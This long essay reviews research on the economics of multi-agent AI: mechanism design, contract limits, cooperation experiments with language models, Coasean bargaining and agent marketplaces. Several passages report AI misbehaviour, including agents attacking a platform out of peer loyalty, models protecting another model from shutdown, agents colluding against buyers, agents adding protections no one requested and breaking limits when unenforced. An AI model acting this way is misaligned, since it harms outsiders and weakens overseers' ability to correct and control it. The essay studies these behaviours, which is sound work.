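Suppose two agents maintain a system worth 10 when it works. One of two servers has failed, and each is equally likely to be the one. Agent A can fix the first for 1 and the second for 7, while agent B can fix the first for 7 and the second for 1. The contract can't depend on which server failed. If it always assigns the repair to A, the net value is 9 half the time and 3 the other half, for an average of 6. If it could assign the repair to whichever agent can do it for 1, the net value would always be 9.

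But instead of giving orders, a contract could pay 5 to whoever gets the system working again. The agent with the cheap repair would gain 4 by doing it and the other would lose 2, so the right agent does the job and the value is 9. Selfish agents can use information that the contract lacks, so an incomplete contract doesn't always cause a loss.

Huang and colleagues therefore need a stronger assumption, which they call strict incontractibility. It states that under any mechanism the designer can use, there is some chance that none of the best outcomes is an equilibrium.

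### How much of the conclusion is in the assumption

From this assumption, they prove that selfish agents fall short of the best possible welfare on average, whatever the mechanism. In the situations the assumption describes, every equilibrium is worse than the best outcome, and in all other situations an equilibrium can at most match it. The proof is valid, but the assumption already contains nearly all of the conclusion.

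The appendix has a better argument. Suppose an agent can defect without changing anything that the designer can verify. The payment must then be the same whether the agent cooperates or defects, so it can't affect the agent's choice, and a selfish agent will defect for the private gain. A similar argument applies if the largest reward or fine the designer can use is smaller than the gain from defecting. In both cases, the contract's failure follows from assumptions about evidence and money.

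These conditions are narrower than the paper's title suggests, because the evidence must be exactly the same in both cases. In the goldmine example, the employer couldn't see effort either, but hard work made a good find more likely, so a bonus for good finds was enough. The economists Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole raised a broader objection in 1999, arguing that parties who can't describe future events can still write a contract in terms of payoffs, if they can forecast those payoffs and commit not to renegotiate. Huang and colleagues reply that other economists have challenged the commitment not to renegotiate. This reply weakens the objection, but it doesn't show that most contracts between AI agents have unavoidable losses.

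They also claim that the loss has a lower limit that applies to every mechanism. This doesn't follow from the theorem alone, because a series of ever better mechanisms could have losses of 1, ½, ¼ and so on, all positive but with no lower limit above zero. The appendix fills this gap for a finite number of situations and actions:

loss ≥ (probability of the rarest situation) × (smallest shortfall from the best outcome)

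If the rarest situation has a probability of 1% and the smallest shortfall is 2, the loss is at least 0.02. The argument also requires that agents don't randomise, since agents that nearly always choose the best actions could have an average shortfall smaller than the smallest shortfall in the formula. Under these conditions there is a lower limit, but it may be tiny.

In the May 2026 version of *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough*, Huang and colleagues wrote that no "realistic" mechanism could eliminate the loss. Their abstract for ICML, a machine-learning conference, replaces "realistic" with "common", which seems closer to what they prove.

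Prosocial agents can close the gap if λ is large enough, because they no longer want the private gain. They must also know which outcome is best, so the solution relies on agents having information that isn't in the contract.

### Games with hidden effort

Huang and colleagues tested the theory with GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini, GPT-4o, Grok-4.1-Fast and Gemma-4-31B. The models played 27,000 one-shot games, each either a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt. In a stag hunt, cooperating is worthwhile only if the other player is likely to cooperate too. Each game was presented through a story, such as two rival companies deciding how strictly to police misuse of their AI models. In half of the games, each player also chose between high and low effort, which no contract could depend on.

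The two players negotiated for up to five turns. In some games their agreement was not binding, and in others a program enforced it by fining players, moving points between them or changing their actions. The program could force a player to cooperate but not to try hard.

One set of payoffs that fits their formulas shows what this leaves open. If the contract makes both players cooperate, their payoffs are:

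| First player's effort | Second player: high | Second player: low |
|---|---|---|
| High | 10, 10 | 7, 12 |
| Low | 12, 7 | 6, 6 |

Selfish players have an equilibrium in which one works hard and the other doesn't, for a total of 19, only 5% less than the best total of 20. But two identical agents may struggle to decide which of them should work hard. If each randomises so that the other does equally well at either effort level, each works hard only a third of the time and the expected total is 16. Agents with λ above 2 would both keep working hard.

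Huang and colleagues label their scores "efficiency", but the figures match what they define elsewhere as accuracy, the share of games that end in exactly the best joint outcome. A total of 19 out of 20 would therefore count as a failure. These are the average scores in the prisoner's dilemma with hidden effort:

| | Told to be selfish | No instruction | Told to be prosocial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforced contract | 38.9% | 87.3% | 99.9% |
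| Unenforced contract | 10.4% | 88.7% | 100.0% |
| No contract | 0.0% | 9.2% | 99.5% |

Even with enforced contracts, selfish agents scored 61 points lower on accuracy than prosocial agents without contracts. The difference in earnings was smaller, with selfish agents earning 63% as much. In the games without an effort choice, the accuracy gap shrank to 16 points, which was too small to distinguish from chance. This supports the theory, because contracts worked much better when they could cover everything that mattered.

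The middle column considerably weakens the main claim. Models with an enforced contract and no instruction about their motives reached 87.3%, so prosocial instructions added only 12.6 points. Much of the original gap came from telling the models to be selfish, which few owners would do so bluntly.

The models scored just as well when the contract was unenforced, so the result doesn't show that enforcement was enough. A purely selfish player would ignore an unenforced promise, but these models kept it and also worked hard, although the contract couldn't mention effort. They seem to have some tendency to honour the spirit of an agreement. However, in at least one published prompt the researchers told the player to honour its commitment, so it's hard to say how much of this tendency is the models' own.

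Huang and colleagues estimate λ at roughly zero for four of the five models and at about 4 or more for GPT-4o, the only one that doesn't reason at length before answering. They conclude that most models are not prosocial by default. But the estimates come from games with no contract, where the four models behaved selfishly, so a low λ doesn't predict how the same models act after making a promise.

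The near-perfect scores in the last column are also less impressive than they look, because the prompt told these agents to maximise the group's total and showed them the payoffs. They only had to find the largest total, so the experiment doesn't test whether a modest concern for others would have been enough.

### Fishing in a shared lake

In longer games, agents must also show restraint over time. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin et al., 2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation in which language models repeatedly share a resource that grows back if they leave enough of it. All but the most powerful models failed to sustain the resource, and even the best sustained it to the end in fewer than 54% of runs. Communication between the agents was essential for sustaining it.

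Selfishness may not have been the only cause, since an agent can also overfish when it doesn't foresee the result. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) describes a prompt that addresses this by stating how much each agent can take before the stock shrinks, but includes no instruction to care about anyone else.

Huang and colleagues ran a new version of the fishing game 900 times with the same five models as in the one-shot games. Five agents fish in a lake for up to 12 months. The lake starts with 100 tons of fish, its maximum, and the fish left each month double up to that limit. If each agent takes 10 tons a month, the remaining 50 grow back to 100, and the group can catch 600 tons in a year. If the stock falls below 5 tons, it never recovers. In some runs, the growth rate varied unpredictably.

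Replacing five selfish agents with five prosocial ones raised the total catch by about 120 tons, averaged over all kinds of contract, and made the lake's fish last about four months longer. In the predictable lake, unenforced agreements added 32 tons to the catch, while enforced contracts reduced it by 28 tons.

The enforced contracts reduced the catch because the agents set limits that were far too strict. On a scale where 1 means taking everything the lake can sustainably provide, efficiency was 0.65 with enforced contracts, compared with 0.84 for selfish agents without a contract. The lake did last longer, 8.3 months instead of 6.2. The agents renegotiated in only 12.2% of the rounds in which the contract was clearly inefficient.

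In one run, the lake held 70 tons and the agents agreed to take 6 tons each in the coming month and 10 each once the lake was full. The program that enforced the agreement gave everyone 6 tons every month until the agents replaced it. At that rate, the lake would be full after two months, and from then on the group would give up 20 of the 50 tons it could safely take each month.

This failure has little to do with incomplete contracts, because a limit of 10 tons per agent is easy to write and check. Better drafting would help as much as better motives would. Enforcement also partly worked. In a separate test with Grok-4.1-Fast and a fixed limit of 3 tons, agents tried to exceed the limit 85% of the time when they believed nobody would enforce it, and 51% of the time when they believed somebody would.

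### How models treat one another without instructions

Huang and colleagues used prompts to make agents prosocial. In *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026) examine whether current models show concern for other AI models without being asked. They define welfare regard as a disposition to consider, for others' own sake, how one's actions might benefit or harm them. They measure only behaviour that looks like such concern, and leave open whether AI models have any welfare to protect.

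They tested Kimi K3, Grok 4.3, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in seven settings, with each model also playing the recipient. The four main settings were:

| Role of the tested model | Situation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Manager | A reviewer insults the model's subagent | Claude comforted the subagent most often and Grok almost never |
| Coworker | Another agent can't run its jobs because the queue is full | Grok gave up places most often, but only 17 points separated the models |
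| Peer | Another agent posts that it is stuck on a proof | Kimi gave the most comfort, and Gemini offered practical help in 29% of sessions |
| Researcher | A user requests an experiment that might harm another model | Claude did most to protect the subject and Gemini almost nothing |

The other three were two more coworker settings and one in which the model monitored conversations between agents.

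Across all the settings, Claude showed apparent concern 38% of the time and the other models 27% to 32%. This ranking depends on averaging very different acts, such as offering a kind word and losing a place in a queue. Claude was more generous with comfort than with practical help, while GPT was the opposite. Grok was second lowest overall but highest in two settings. All three researchers work at Anthropic, which makes Claude, or in its fellowship programme, so an independent replication would be useful.

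In the researcher setting, the models sometimes added protections that nobody had requested. In experiments built around impossible tasks, Claude gave the subject a way to leave in 29% of cases, GPT in 18% and Gemini in 2%. In 15% of cases, Claude also wrote a message afterwards explaining what had happened. Protections appeared in 3% of cases when the experiment measured whether models cheat under pressure, and in 43% when the user was just curious to watch a model spiral. Cassel and colleagues saw no model secretly sabotage an experiment.

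Concern also depended on who the recipient appeared to be. Claude and Gemini treated models from their own family better than others, while Grok treated other Groks worse. When Cassel and colleagues swapped the labels in one of the coworker settings, Claude shared resources 51% of the time with a GPT model labelled as Claude, but only 15% with a Claude model labelled as GPT. Its stated reason was usually efficiency when it shared with supposed Claudes, and the need to focus on its own task when it refused others.

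If a system relied on this kind of concern, λ in the formula would depend on the name an agent gave, and an agent could get better treatment by claiming to be Claude. Cassel and colleagues also point out that the people the agents act for would suffer, for example if a lender's agent gave better terms to customers whose agents came from its own model family.

Some other patterns look more like real concern. Claude was much more likely to abandon its own task for a peer that expressed strong distress than for one that was moderately upset. As a monitor, it always intervened in a hostile conversation if doing so left fewer than three others unreviewed, and intervened less often as that number grew. It also showed more concern for larger models, with a rank correlation of 0.86 between size and concern across 66 experimental subjects, where 1 would be a perfect match.

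Cassel and colleagues admit that these patterns don't show why a model acts as it does. It may simply be imitating human manners or avoiding anything that resembles harm, and it may behave differently if its input looks like a test. They also mostly studied pairs of agents, so the results may not carry over to large groups.

The bigger problem for social welfare is that an agent can care about another agent without caring about that agent's stakeholder. An agent that gives up its place in a queue makes its own user wait longer. This may be worthwhile if the other user's job is more urgent, but the agent would have to find out whether it is. Comforting the other agent doesn't help either user unless it improves the work.

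### One selfish agent among prosocial ones

Prosocial agents are easy to exploit. If four agents each take 10 tons from a full lake and a fifth takes 56, only 4 tons are left and the lake collapses. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that one selfish agent can cause this and gain relative to the others.

They also prove that in a strict social dilemma, where an agent always does better by defecting, everyone is better off if all the agents cooperate than if all defect. But each owner chooses only its own agent, and in the prisoner's dilemma above, this choice puts the owners in the same dilemma as the agents. If the other owner deploys a prosocial agent, an owner gets 0 with a selfish agent and −1 with a prosocial one. If the other owner deploys a selfish agent, the payoffs are −2 with a selfish agent and −3 with a prosocial one.

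Huang and colleagues suggest that agents could inspect each other's code and cooperate only with agents they can verify are prosocial. They also cite the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who found that communities often protect shared resources by monitoring their members and punishing those who break the rules. Both remedies reintroduce a mechanism, because an owner would have a selfish reason to deploy a prosocial agent only if others could recognise it and treated it better as a result.

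### Altruists who get in each other's way

Huang and colleagues also cite a proof that altruism can make outcomes worse in congestion games. This can happen even with two agents. Suppose a shared tool takes 4 minutes if one agent uses it and 8 minutes each if both do. Agent A's private tool takes 10 minutes and agent B's takes 5.

If both are selfish, A always uses the shared tool, because even 8 minutes is less than 10. B then uses its private tool. The total is 4 + 5 = 9 minutes, the lowest possible.

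Now suppose both agents care only about the total, and B is on the shared tool while A uses its private one. The total is 14 minutes. A stays where it is because joining B would raise the total to 16, and B stays because leaving on its own would raise it to 15. They would have to switch at the same time to reach 9. Selfish agents can't get stuck here because A would join B on the shared tool, and B would then leave.

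Huang and colleagues reply that congestion games aren't social dilemmas, because no action is always the cooperative one. Their theorem then still holds, but it doesn't cover systems such as the ten agents and their shared tool, where the fifth user helps the group and the seventh harms it. Their proof that a positive λ never removes an efficient equilibrium is a better reply. The 9-minute outcome is still an equilibrium for the two altruists, so a platform could recommend it and both would follow the recommendation.

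### More cooperation, less welfare

The fishing contracts kept the lake alive longer but reduced the catch. *Evolutionary mechanisms that promote cooperation may not promote social welfare* (Han, Duong and Perc, 2024) reports a similar conflict in a simulated population of 50 players who tend to copy whoever is doing well. In its prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators get 1 each, two defectors get 0 each, and when a defector meets a cooperator, the defector gets 2 and the cooperator gets −1.

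Some players also give up 1 unit of payoff to punish defectors or reward cooperators. Punishment usually produces more cooperation than rewards do, but less welfare. If a punishment takes 3 from the defector, for example, the two players' payoffs total −3 when a punisher meets a defector, compared with 1 if the cooperator had not punished and 0 if both players had defected. Making punishment harsher relative to what the punisher gives up usually lowered welfare.

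However, rewards have a built-in advantage in this model. If a player gives up 1 so that another player gets 3, their combined payoff rises by 2. Two players who reward each other therefore get 3 each instead of 1, although they cooperate no more than ordinary cooperators do. An ordinary transfer of money wouldn't raise the combined payoff.

The results for incentives from an outside institution are more useful, because Han and colleagues subtract the institution's costs and vary how efficiently it spends its budget. Welfare peaked at about 80% cooperation when each unit spent on punishment reduced defectors' payoffs by 3 units, and at about 50% when each unit spent on rewards gave cooperators only 0.7 units. Beyond those points, the costs of increasing cooperation further exceeded the benefits.

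This is a problem for anyone who judges a system by how often its agents cooperate. It's less of a problem for prosocial agents, whose objective is welfare itself and who may not need rewards or punishments. But the calculation should also include the cost of training and checking such agents.

### Loyalty to the wrong group

Agents that care about each other can still harm outsiders. In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. The evaluation organisation METR found that the agents had joined in from "a general inclination to help their peers". Cassel and colleagues, who quote METR's report, aren't sure that concern for one another was the cause.

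The formula for a prosocial agent permits this because W sums over whichever parties the designer includes. Suppose two sellers' agents can agree on a higher price that brings each seller 5 and costs buyers 16 in total. If W covers only the sellers, the deal raises W by 10, and a higher λ makes the agents favor it more strongly. If W also includes the buyers, the deal lowers W by 6, and agents with a large enough λ reject it.

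Loyalty between agents is especially risky when one is supposed to check the other. Cassel and colleagues point out that surveillance, modification and shutdown might count as harms to an AI system, so an agent that cares about another may want to shield it from its overseers. They cite an experiment in which all eight models acted to protect another model from shutdown. They haven't shown that caring about others' welfare leads to this kind of collusion, and they note that it could also make agents behave more safely.

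A developer therefore has to decide whose welfare an agent should care about, and people other than the agent's users have a stake in that decision. *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough* shares three authors with a poster by Guzman Piedrahita, Jin and colleagues, *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment*. The poster calls for designed institutions as well as aligned agents. It also calls for humans to have a say in those institutions' values for as long as humans bear the consequences.

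## The view that good individual agents and free exchange are enough

A developer who cannot decide whose welfare an agent should serve could choose only its user's. On this view, developers should build capable agents that are loyal to their users and let those agents trade freely. Hardly anybody defends this view without qualification. Krier's *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* (2025) comes closest. Krier, who leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity, describes a world in which everybody has an agent that acts as "a fiduciary extension of yourself", and the state mainly protects rights, enforces contracts and forbids catastrophic risks.

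### What a competitive market can guarantee

The oldest argument for free exchange is the first welfare theorem. An outcome is Pareto efficient if no change could make somebody better off without making somebody else worse off. According to the theorem, every competitive equilibrium is Pareto efficient if:

- no buyer or seller is large enough to influence prices
- everything that affects anybody's welfare has a market and a price
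- buyers and sellers know what they are trading
- people always want at least a little more of something

For an economy that only exchanges goods, the proof is short and doesn't involve a planner. Suppose a different allocation would make one person better off and nobody worse off. At current prices, that person can't afford their new share, or they would have bought it already. Everybody else's new share must cost at least as much as what they have now, or they could have bought something better. The new allocation therefore costs more than all the goods in the economy are worth, so there aren't enough goods to carry it out.

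The ten agents sharing a tool do not meet the second condition, because access to the tool has no price. Pareto efficiency is also a weak standard. An outcome in which one person owns everything is Pareto efficient, because giving anything to others would leave the owner worse off.

### Knowledge that no designer has

The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that a planner could never collect the facts needed to plan an economy, because they are scattered among millions of people and keep changing. In his example, either a source of tin disappears or somebody finds a new use for tin. The price rises, and users everywhere economise without needing to know which happened.

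Krier applies this to AI. He thinks people who picture advanced AI as one all-knowing mind are repeating the planner's mistake, and he expects many kinds of specialised agents instead. For example, only an agent close to its user would know that she tolerates loud music on Saturdays but not on Sundays.

This is a strong argument against a designer who assigns jobs or tools directly. It also counts against the 5.5-minute fee, which the platform could set only because it knew how long both tools take. But it is much weaker against an auction, where the platform learns from the bids what the slots are worth. Prices also convey information only about things people trade. The price of tin reflects the miners' wages, but not the sleep the mine's neighbours lose, unless they can charge for it.

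### A factory and its neighbour

Coase's answer is to let the neighbours charge for it, or pay to stop it. Suppose a factory gains 50 from a noisy machine that costs its neighbour 80. Measured against a quiet factory, bargaining leads to these results:

| Who holds the right | Without a deal | With free bargaining | Factory | Neighbour | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour (right to quiet) | Quiet | Quiet, because the factory would pay at most 50 and the neighbour wants at least 80 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
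| Factory (right to make noise) | Noise, for a total of −30 | Quiet, because the neighbour pays the factory, say, 65 | 65 | −65 | 0 |

The machine stays off no matter who holds the right, and the right determines only who pays. If the factory gained 100 from running it, the machine would run in either case.

But making a deal also costs something. When the factory holds the right, the deal creates a gain of only 30, so legal fees of 40 would prevent it. If AI agents could negotiate the same deal for 1, it would go ahead. Economists call such expenses transaction costs, and the recent case for AI agents depends on reducing them.

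According to *The Coase Theorem and Ideal Exchanges* (2025), Coase's original work does not exactly state the theorem named after him. *Applications of the Coase Theorem* (2020) gives a formal version and links it to the first welfare theorem, since assigning the right creates the missing market. This version assumes that people maximise their utility and that owning a right does not change how much they value it. In practice, people often demand far more to give something up than they would pay to get it. Krier leaves open whether agents should correct this habit or represent it faithfully.

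The neighbour must also have enough money to pay the factory to stop. If she has only 40, she cannot, and the total stays at −30. Krier accepts that a poor farmer might sell pollution rights cheaply because he needs cash. He therefore treats the starting rights as a constitutional choice, based on existing law and changed through democratic politics. Free exchange cannot determine those rights, because people must have them before they can trade.

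### Bargaining for pennies

Krier imagines a delivery truck approaching a street where a child has asthma. The family's agent asks a high price to allow diesel fumes, and the truck's agent compares that price with the cost of a detour. If a neighbour in labour needs to reach the hospital, everyone's agents drop their prices to clear the road. He thinks a negotiation that costs $10,000 in legal fees today might cost pennies in computing.

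Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity?*, make a more cautious economic case. They expect agents to find prices, negotiate terms, write contracts and check compliance at very low cost. An agent can run many negotiations at once and has no reason to hurry, so it could start bargaining over a summer rental more than a year ahead. It could also keep its user from choosing the wrong phone contract, a mistake that firms now profit from.

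*The Agentic Economy*, by Rothschild, Mobius and colleagues at Microsoft Research (2025), argues that the larger economic effect of generative AI lies in easier communication between consumers and businesses. In a June 2026 interview with The Dong-A Ilbo, a South Korean newspaper, David Rothschild gave the example of someone who stays with the same accountant to avoid explaining her finances again to a new one. He expects agents to intensify competition on price and quality. Obadia (2026), in a programme thesis for the British research agency ARIA, claims that AI is already "collapsing" transaction costs.

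These are mostly predictions. Shahidi and colleagues say the net effect on welfare is still an empirical question, and point out that making transactions easier creates externalities of its own. If tailoring a job application takes no effort, applicants send far more of them, and employers find it harder to pick the right person. The effort of applying used to show that an applicant was serious. Shahidi and colleagues expect some platforms to restore a barrier of this kind, for instance by charging for each post.

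### What each side hides

People can still bluff when bargaining is easy. In 1983, the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite studied a buyer and a seller who keep their valuations private and for whom a trade may or may not be worthwhile. They proved that no set of rules can guarantee a trade whenever it would benefit the pair, unless an outsider adds money or the rules force someone to take part at a loss.

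Suppose the factory holds the right to make noise. Its gain and the neighbour's loss could each be anything from 0 to 100, all equally likely, and each side knows only its own figure. The factory writes down a demand and the neighbour an offer. If the offer is high enough, they trade at the midpoint. In a well-known equilibrium of this game:

factory's demand = ⅔ × its gain + 25

neighbour's offer = ⅔ × her loss + 8⅓

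If the factory gains 50 from making noise and the neighbour loses 80, the factory demands 58.3 to stop and the neighbour offers 61.7, so they settle at 60. If the factory gains 60 instead, it demands 65 and the deal fails, although quiet would have made the pair better off by 20. They trade only if the neighbour's loss exceeds the factory's gain by at least 25. On average, they get 84% of the possible benefit, and no rules for voluntary trade can do better in this case without a subsidy.

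More intelligent agents wouldn't solve this, because they would only calculate their bluffs more accurately. Many buyers and sellers of the same good would help, since no single bluff would then affect the price much. Externalities are often harder, because the neighbour can buy quiet only from the factory next door. Krier suggests using cryptographic proofs to protect private data during negotiations. Such a proof might confirm that a child has asthma, but it could not show how much the family would pay for clean air.

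Real negotiations have run into this problem. *Learning to Mitigate Externalities* (Scheid, Capitaine and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2012 study of bargaining between Danish farmers and the waterworks that could pay them to pollute less. The bargaining fell short of Coase's prediction, partly because of strategic behaviour and information asymmetry.

### Learning what to pay the polluter

Coase's theorem usually assumes that both parties know what every outcome is worth to them. Scheid and colleagues, including Jordan, drop this assumption. In their model, an upstream player repeatedly chooses an action that affects a downstream player, as when one firm's pollution reduces another's output. At first, neither player knows what any action is worth, even to itself.

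Without property rights, the downstream player can only adapt to what the upstream player does. Scheid and colleagues prove that if the upstream player learns well which action is best for itself, and that action is bad for the two players together, the pair's total loss grows in proportion to the number of rounds. In the noise example, the better the factory learns that the machine earns it 50, the more consistently it runs the machine, and the pair loses 30 in each round that it does.

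With property rights, the downstream player can pay for a particular action. To find the smallest payment that works, it uses a simpler version of Helou's two-phase method, for actions that don't affect later rounds. The average loss per round then falls to zero. The neighbour pays the factory just over 50 to stay quiet, so she keeps nearly all of the gain of 30.

This strengthens the case for Coase's theorem, but the guarantee requires many rounds of bargaining to be useful. For one standard learning method, the upper bound on the average loss shrinks roughly with the fourth root of the number of rounds, so cutting it to a tenth takes about 10,000 times as many rounds. The paper's simulation ran for 5 million rounds. Agents that trade computing time might bargain that often, but people negotiate over a particular new building only once.

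The proof covers only two players. Helou describes later work by Scheid and colleagues in which players form a tree and payments between neighbours are enough to lead them all to the best joint outcome. Users of a shared tool don't form a tree, because each user slows down all the others.

### Ten agents try to make a deal

The ten agents could still save 20 minutes in total by bargaining. If five switch to the private tool and each of the other five pays a different switcher the equivalent of 3 minutes, every agent loses the equivalent of 8 minutes instead of 10.

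But each agent would prefer to let the others make the deal. If one refuses to sign, the best plan for the remaining nine is for four of them to switch to the private tool. The nine then average 8.2 minutes each, while the outsider finishes in 6 and contributes nothing. Smaller groups have the same problem. If the members always choose their best plan and share the burden equally, they keep dropping out until only two or three are left, one of whom uses the private tool. The total for all ten agents is then 92 minutes instead of 80.

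The agents could agree that the deal is void unless all ten sign. No agent could then benefit from the deal without contributing its share, but any of them could demand most of the 20 minutes for signing. The threat to cancel is also hard to believe, because if one agent refused, the other nine would still gain by making a deal among themselves.

Krier discusses such holdouts using the example of a developer who needs every homeowner in a neighbourhood to agree. He suggests a bargaining club in which each owner privately enters a minimum price and the software makes the developer a single offer. He claims that honesty is the best strategy because every owner receives the same price, so exaggerating can only prevent a deal.

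The owner whose minimum sets the price can gain by overstating it. Suppose three owners would accept 10, 20 and 30, and the developer would pay up to 150 in total. If all three are honest, the lowest price that everybody accepts is 30 each. If the third owner claims that her minimum is 45, the price rises to 45 each, so she gets 15 more and the developer pays 135. Even honest answers can prevent a good project, because a developer who would pay at most 80 in total will refuse to pay 90, although the owners' minimums add up to only 60.

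Krier's other remedy is to tax people on the price they claim. At a tax rate of 1%, an owner who claimed $10 million would owe $100,000. This discourages exaggeration, but somebody must have the power to collect the tax. Krier himself calls the bargaining club "mechanism design in action". He therefore disagrees with mechanism designers mainly about who should write the rules for bargaining, and he would prefer voluntary associations to do so where possible.

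Some bargainers may also have better agents than others. Krier expects the difference to be small, because a billionaire's phone is no better than anybody else's. Shahidi and colleagues point out that an agent's performance may depend on how much computing power its user buys. If so, the factory could outbargain its neighbour by spending more. Krier proposes vouchers or a basic allowance of computing power. These would help people pay for an agent, but not for the deals it negotiates.

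### An agent that serves only its user

An agent is easier to judge if it is loyal only to its user. If such an agent pays $20 too much for a flight, it has made a mistake, and the user can complain or switch to another agent. An agent that also gives weight to the airline's welfare may have overpaid on purpose, and the user can't easily tell generosity from incompetence or a hidden commission.

Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, argue on legal and moral grounds that anyone entitled to use an online service should normally be able to use it through an authorised agent. The agent only exercises its user's right, so it needs no rights of its own. They also expect loyal agents to give ordinary people the kind of help from lawyers and brokers that mainly wealthy people get now. An agent could compare terms, challenge an unfair charge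 or find other customers with the same complaint. Companies already have people to represent their interests, so agents loyal to consumers could improve social welfare as well as individual results.

But users have to know whether their agent is loyal. MIT IDE's *How AI Agents for Commerce Could Shape Future Markets* describes a customer who is happy with the price an agent found but can't tell whether it was the best offer or whether the agent had a reason to promote sponsored products. Stocker and Lehr's *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI* (2025) treats this as another principal-agent problem, with the user as the principal. Krier expects competition to drive out disloyal agents. That seems likely when the failures are obvious, but people won't know to leave an agent if they never see the better offers it passed over. Shahidi and colleagues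 expect agents supplied by a shopping platform to be more likely to steer users towards the platform's interests than agents users bring themselves, though the platform can restrict outside agents' access.

An agent's perfect loyalty to its user also doesn't protect third parties, such as buyers when two sellers' agents agree to raise prices. Krier therefore puts the law first, the provider's rules second and the user's wishes third. Pattison and colleagues would let platforms restrict agents to prevent concrete harms, using the least restrictive means available. They also acknowledge the risk of collusion. This approach relies heavily on the law, but the model that increases political polarisation in Korinek and Balwit's example might not break any law.

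### Better models first

People who favour improving individual agents can also point to practical results. Pattison and colleagues write that agents used to be so limited that there was little point in asking which tasks they should be allowed to do. This has changed since late 2025, largely because the underlying models improved. Most of the evidence for welfare-based design comes from proofs and simulations, and Jordan's music market is one of the few working systems its supporters can name. A developer could therefore reasonably choose to spend additional money on improving the model instead.

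Rothschild, in *Economists can help ensure the AI disruption brings society to the good*, adds that researchers should compare agents with the people they replace, not with an all-knowing ideal. An agent that achieves 84% of the possible benefit may look poor next to a perfect mechanism, but it does much better than a neighbour who never had time to negotiate.

The difference in track records is weaker evidence than it seems, because companies would build few systems for social welfare even if these worked well. Customers pay for what an agent does for them, and no single customer pays to reduce the total delay for ten strangers. Mechanism design also has a long record outside AI, including government auctions of radio spectrum and the algorithm that matches medical graduates to hospitals in the United States. Shahidi and colleagues think capable agents could make matching algorithms practical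 in more markets, because agents could rank thousands of options that a person wouldn't have time to compare. If so, better models would make designed rules more useful.

Pattison and colleagues themselves conclude that the main obstacles to agents acting across the web are "no longer technical". What agents can do for their users now depends mostly on whether other companies give them access, and making models more capable does not settle whether those companies should.

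## How markets of AI agents perform without and with designed rules

If free exchange is enough, capable agents should find nearly all the worthwhile deals by themselves, and extra rules should add little. People who favor designing the system expect problems, but not all the same ones. Jordan thinks a market works badly where one side can profit from hiding what it knows. Mechanism designers predict that selfish agents will waste value under poor rules but not under better ones. Madmon and Tennenholtz expect owners to pick models that gain at one another's expense. Huang and colleagues expect some loss to remain under any rules as long as the agents are selfish, and their fishing experiments also showed that a badly drafted rule can make things worse.

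Most experiments so far vary the models or the information but keep the rules fixed, so they test some of these predictions much better than others.

### A market for employees' belongings

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) comes close to free exchange between agents. In December 2025, 69 employees in San Francisco each got a $100 budget and told Claude, in an interview of less than ten minutes, what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how they wanted it to negotiate. Their agents then posted listings and haggled on Slack, taking turns in random order, with no auction, fee or set format for offers. Nobody could step in once trading had started. The employees later met to hand over the goods.

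The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, from more than 500 listed items. Participants rated the deals at around 4 on a scale from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other), and 46% said they would pay for such a service. One agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to the one he already had. The results are good evidence that agents can trade simple goods without a designer, but measuring how much value they missed would require knowing what every item was worth to every employee.

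Anthropic also ran three copies of the market that didn't lead to real exchanges. In the real market and one of the copies, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, one of the strongest models at the time. In the other two copies, each employee had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's smallest model, instead, so the same people were selling the same things with different agents.

| Outcome | Opus compared with Haiku | Could it be chance? |
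|---|---|---|
| Deals per person | 2.07 more | Very unlikely |
| Chance that a listed item sells | 6.6 points higher | Possibly |
| Price when selling the same item | $2.68 higher | Unlikely |
| Price when buying the same item | $2.45 lower | Unlikely |
| Satisfaction with a deal (1 to 7) | 0.22 higher | Quite possibly |

The median price was $12, so a couple of dollars is a lot. In one case, the same seller sold the same broken bicycle to the same buyer for $65 with Opus and $38 with Haiku.

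A higher price moves money from the buyer to the seller, so it doesn't by itself change their combined total. But a stronger model gets its owner a better price, which gives each owner a reason to upgrade. If both moved from Haiku to Opus, the two effects would nearly cancel out, and the average price would rise by only an estimated 23 cents. Both owners might then be paying for better models with almost no change in price, much as Madmon and Tennenholtz would predict.

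But Opus users also closed more deals, and some of those may have created value that weaker agents would have missed. Others may have gone to Opus users instead of Haiku users. Anthropic didn't run a market with only Haiku agents, which would have helped distinguish these two kinds of deals.

### Losing without noticing

Twenty-eight of the employees had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other. Without knowing which model had produced which result, 17 ranked the Opus result higher and 11 the Haiku result. They rated the deals almost equally fair, at 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku. Anthropic concludes that people with weaker agents may not realise they are worse off.

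The ranking is weak evidence for this. A split of 17 to 11 could easily occur by chance, but it could also occur if six in ten people really notice the difference. The fairness ratings are more convincing. The participants had also seen their results from all four markets before they answered, whereas an ordinary user would see only one and have even less information to judge by.

Krier's hope that competition will drive out disloyal agents is therefore hard to extend to weak agents. A platform could help by publishing the prices that different models get for similar goods. Even most supporters of free exchange might accept such a modest rule.

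Telling an agent to bargain hard made no clear difference. Sellers who gave aggressive instructions got about $6 more per item, but they had also set asking prices about $26 higher. After allowing for that, the difference shrank to about a dollar, which could be due to chance. Buyers who gave such instructions didn't pay less. But the employees chose their own instructions, so people who wanted aggressive agents may have differed from the others in ways the analysis missed.

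### Trading books after a short chat

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) was a more controlled sequel. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and chatted with Claude for about five minutes about what they liked to read. Their agents then pitched and traded the books on an open floor, aiming for everyone to go home with one they would enjoy.

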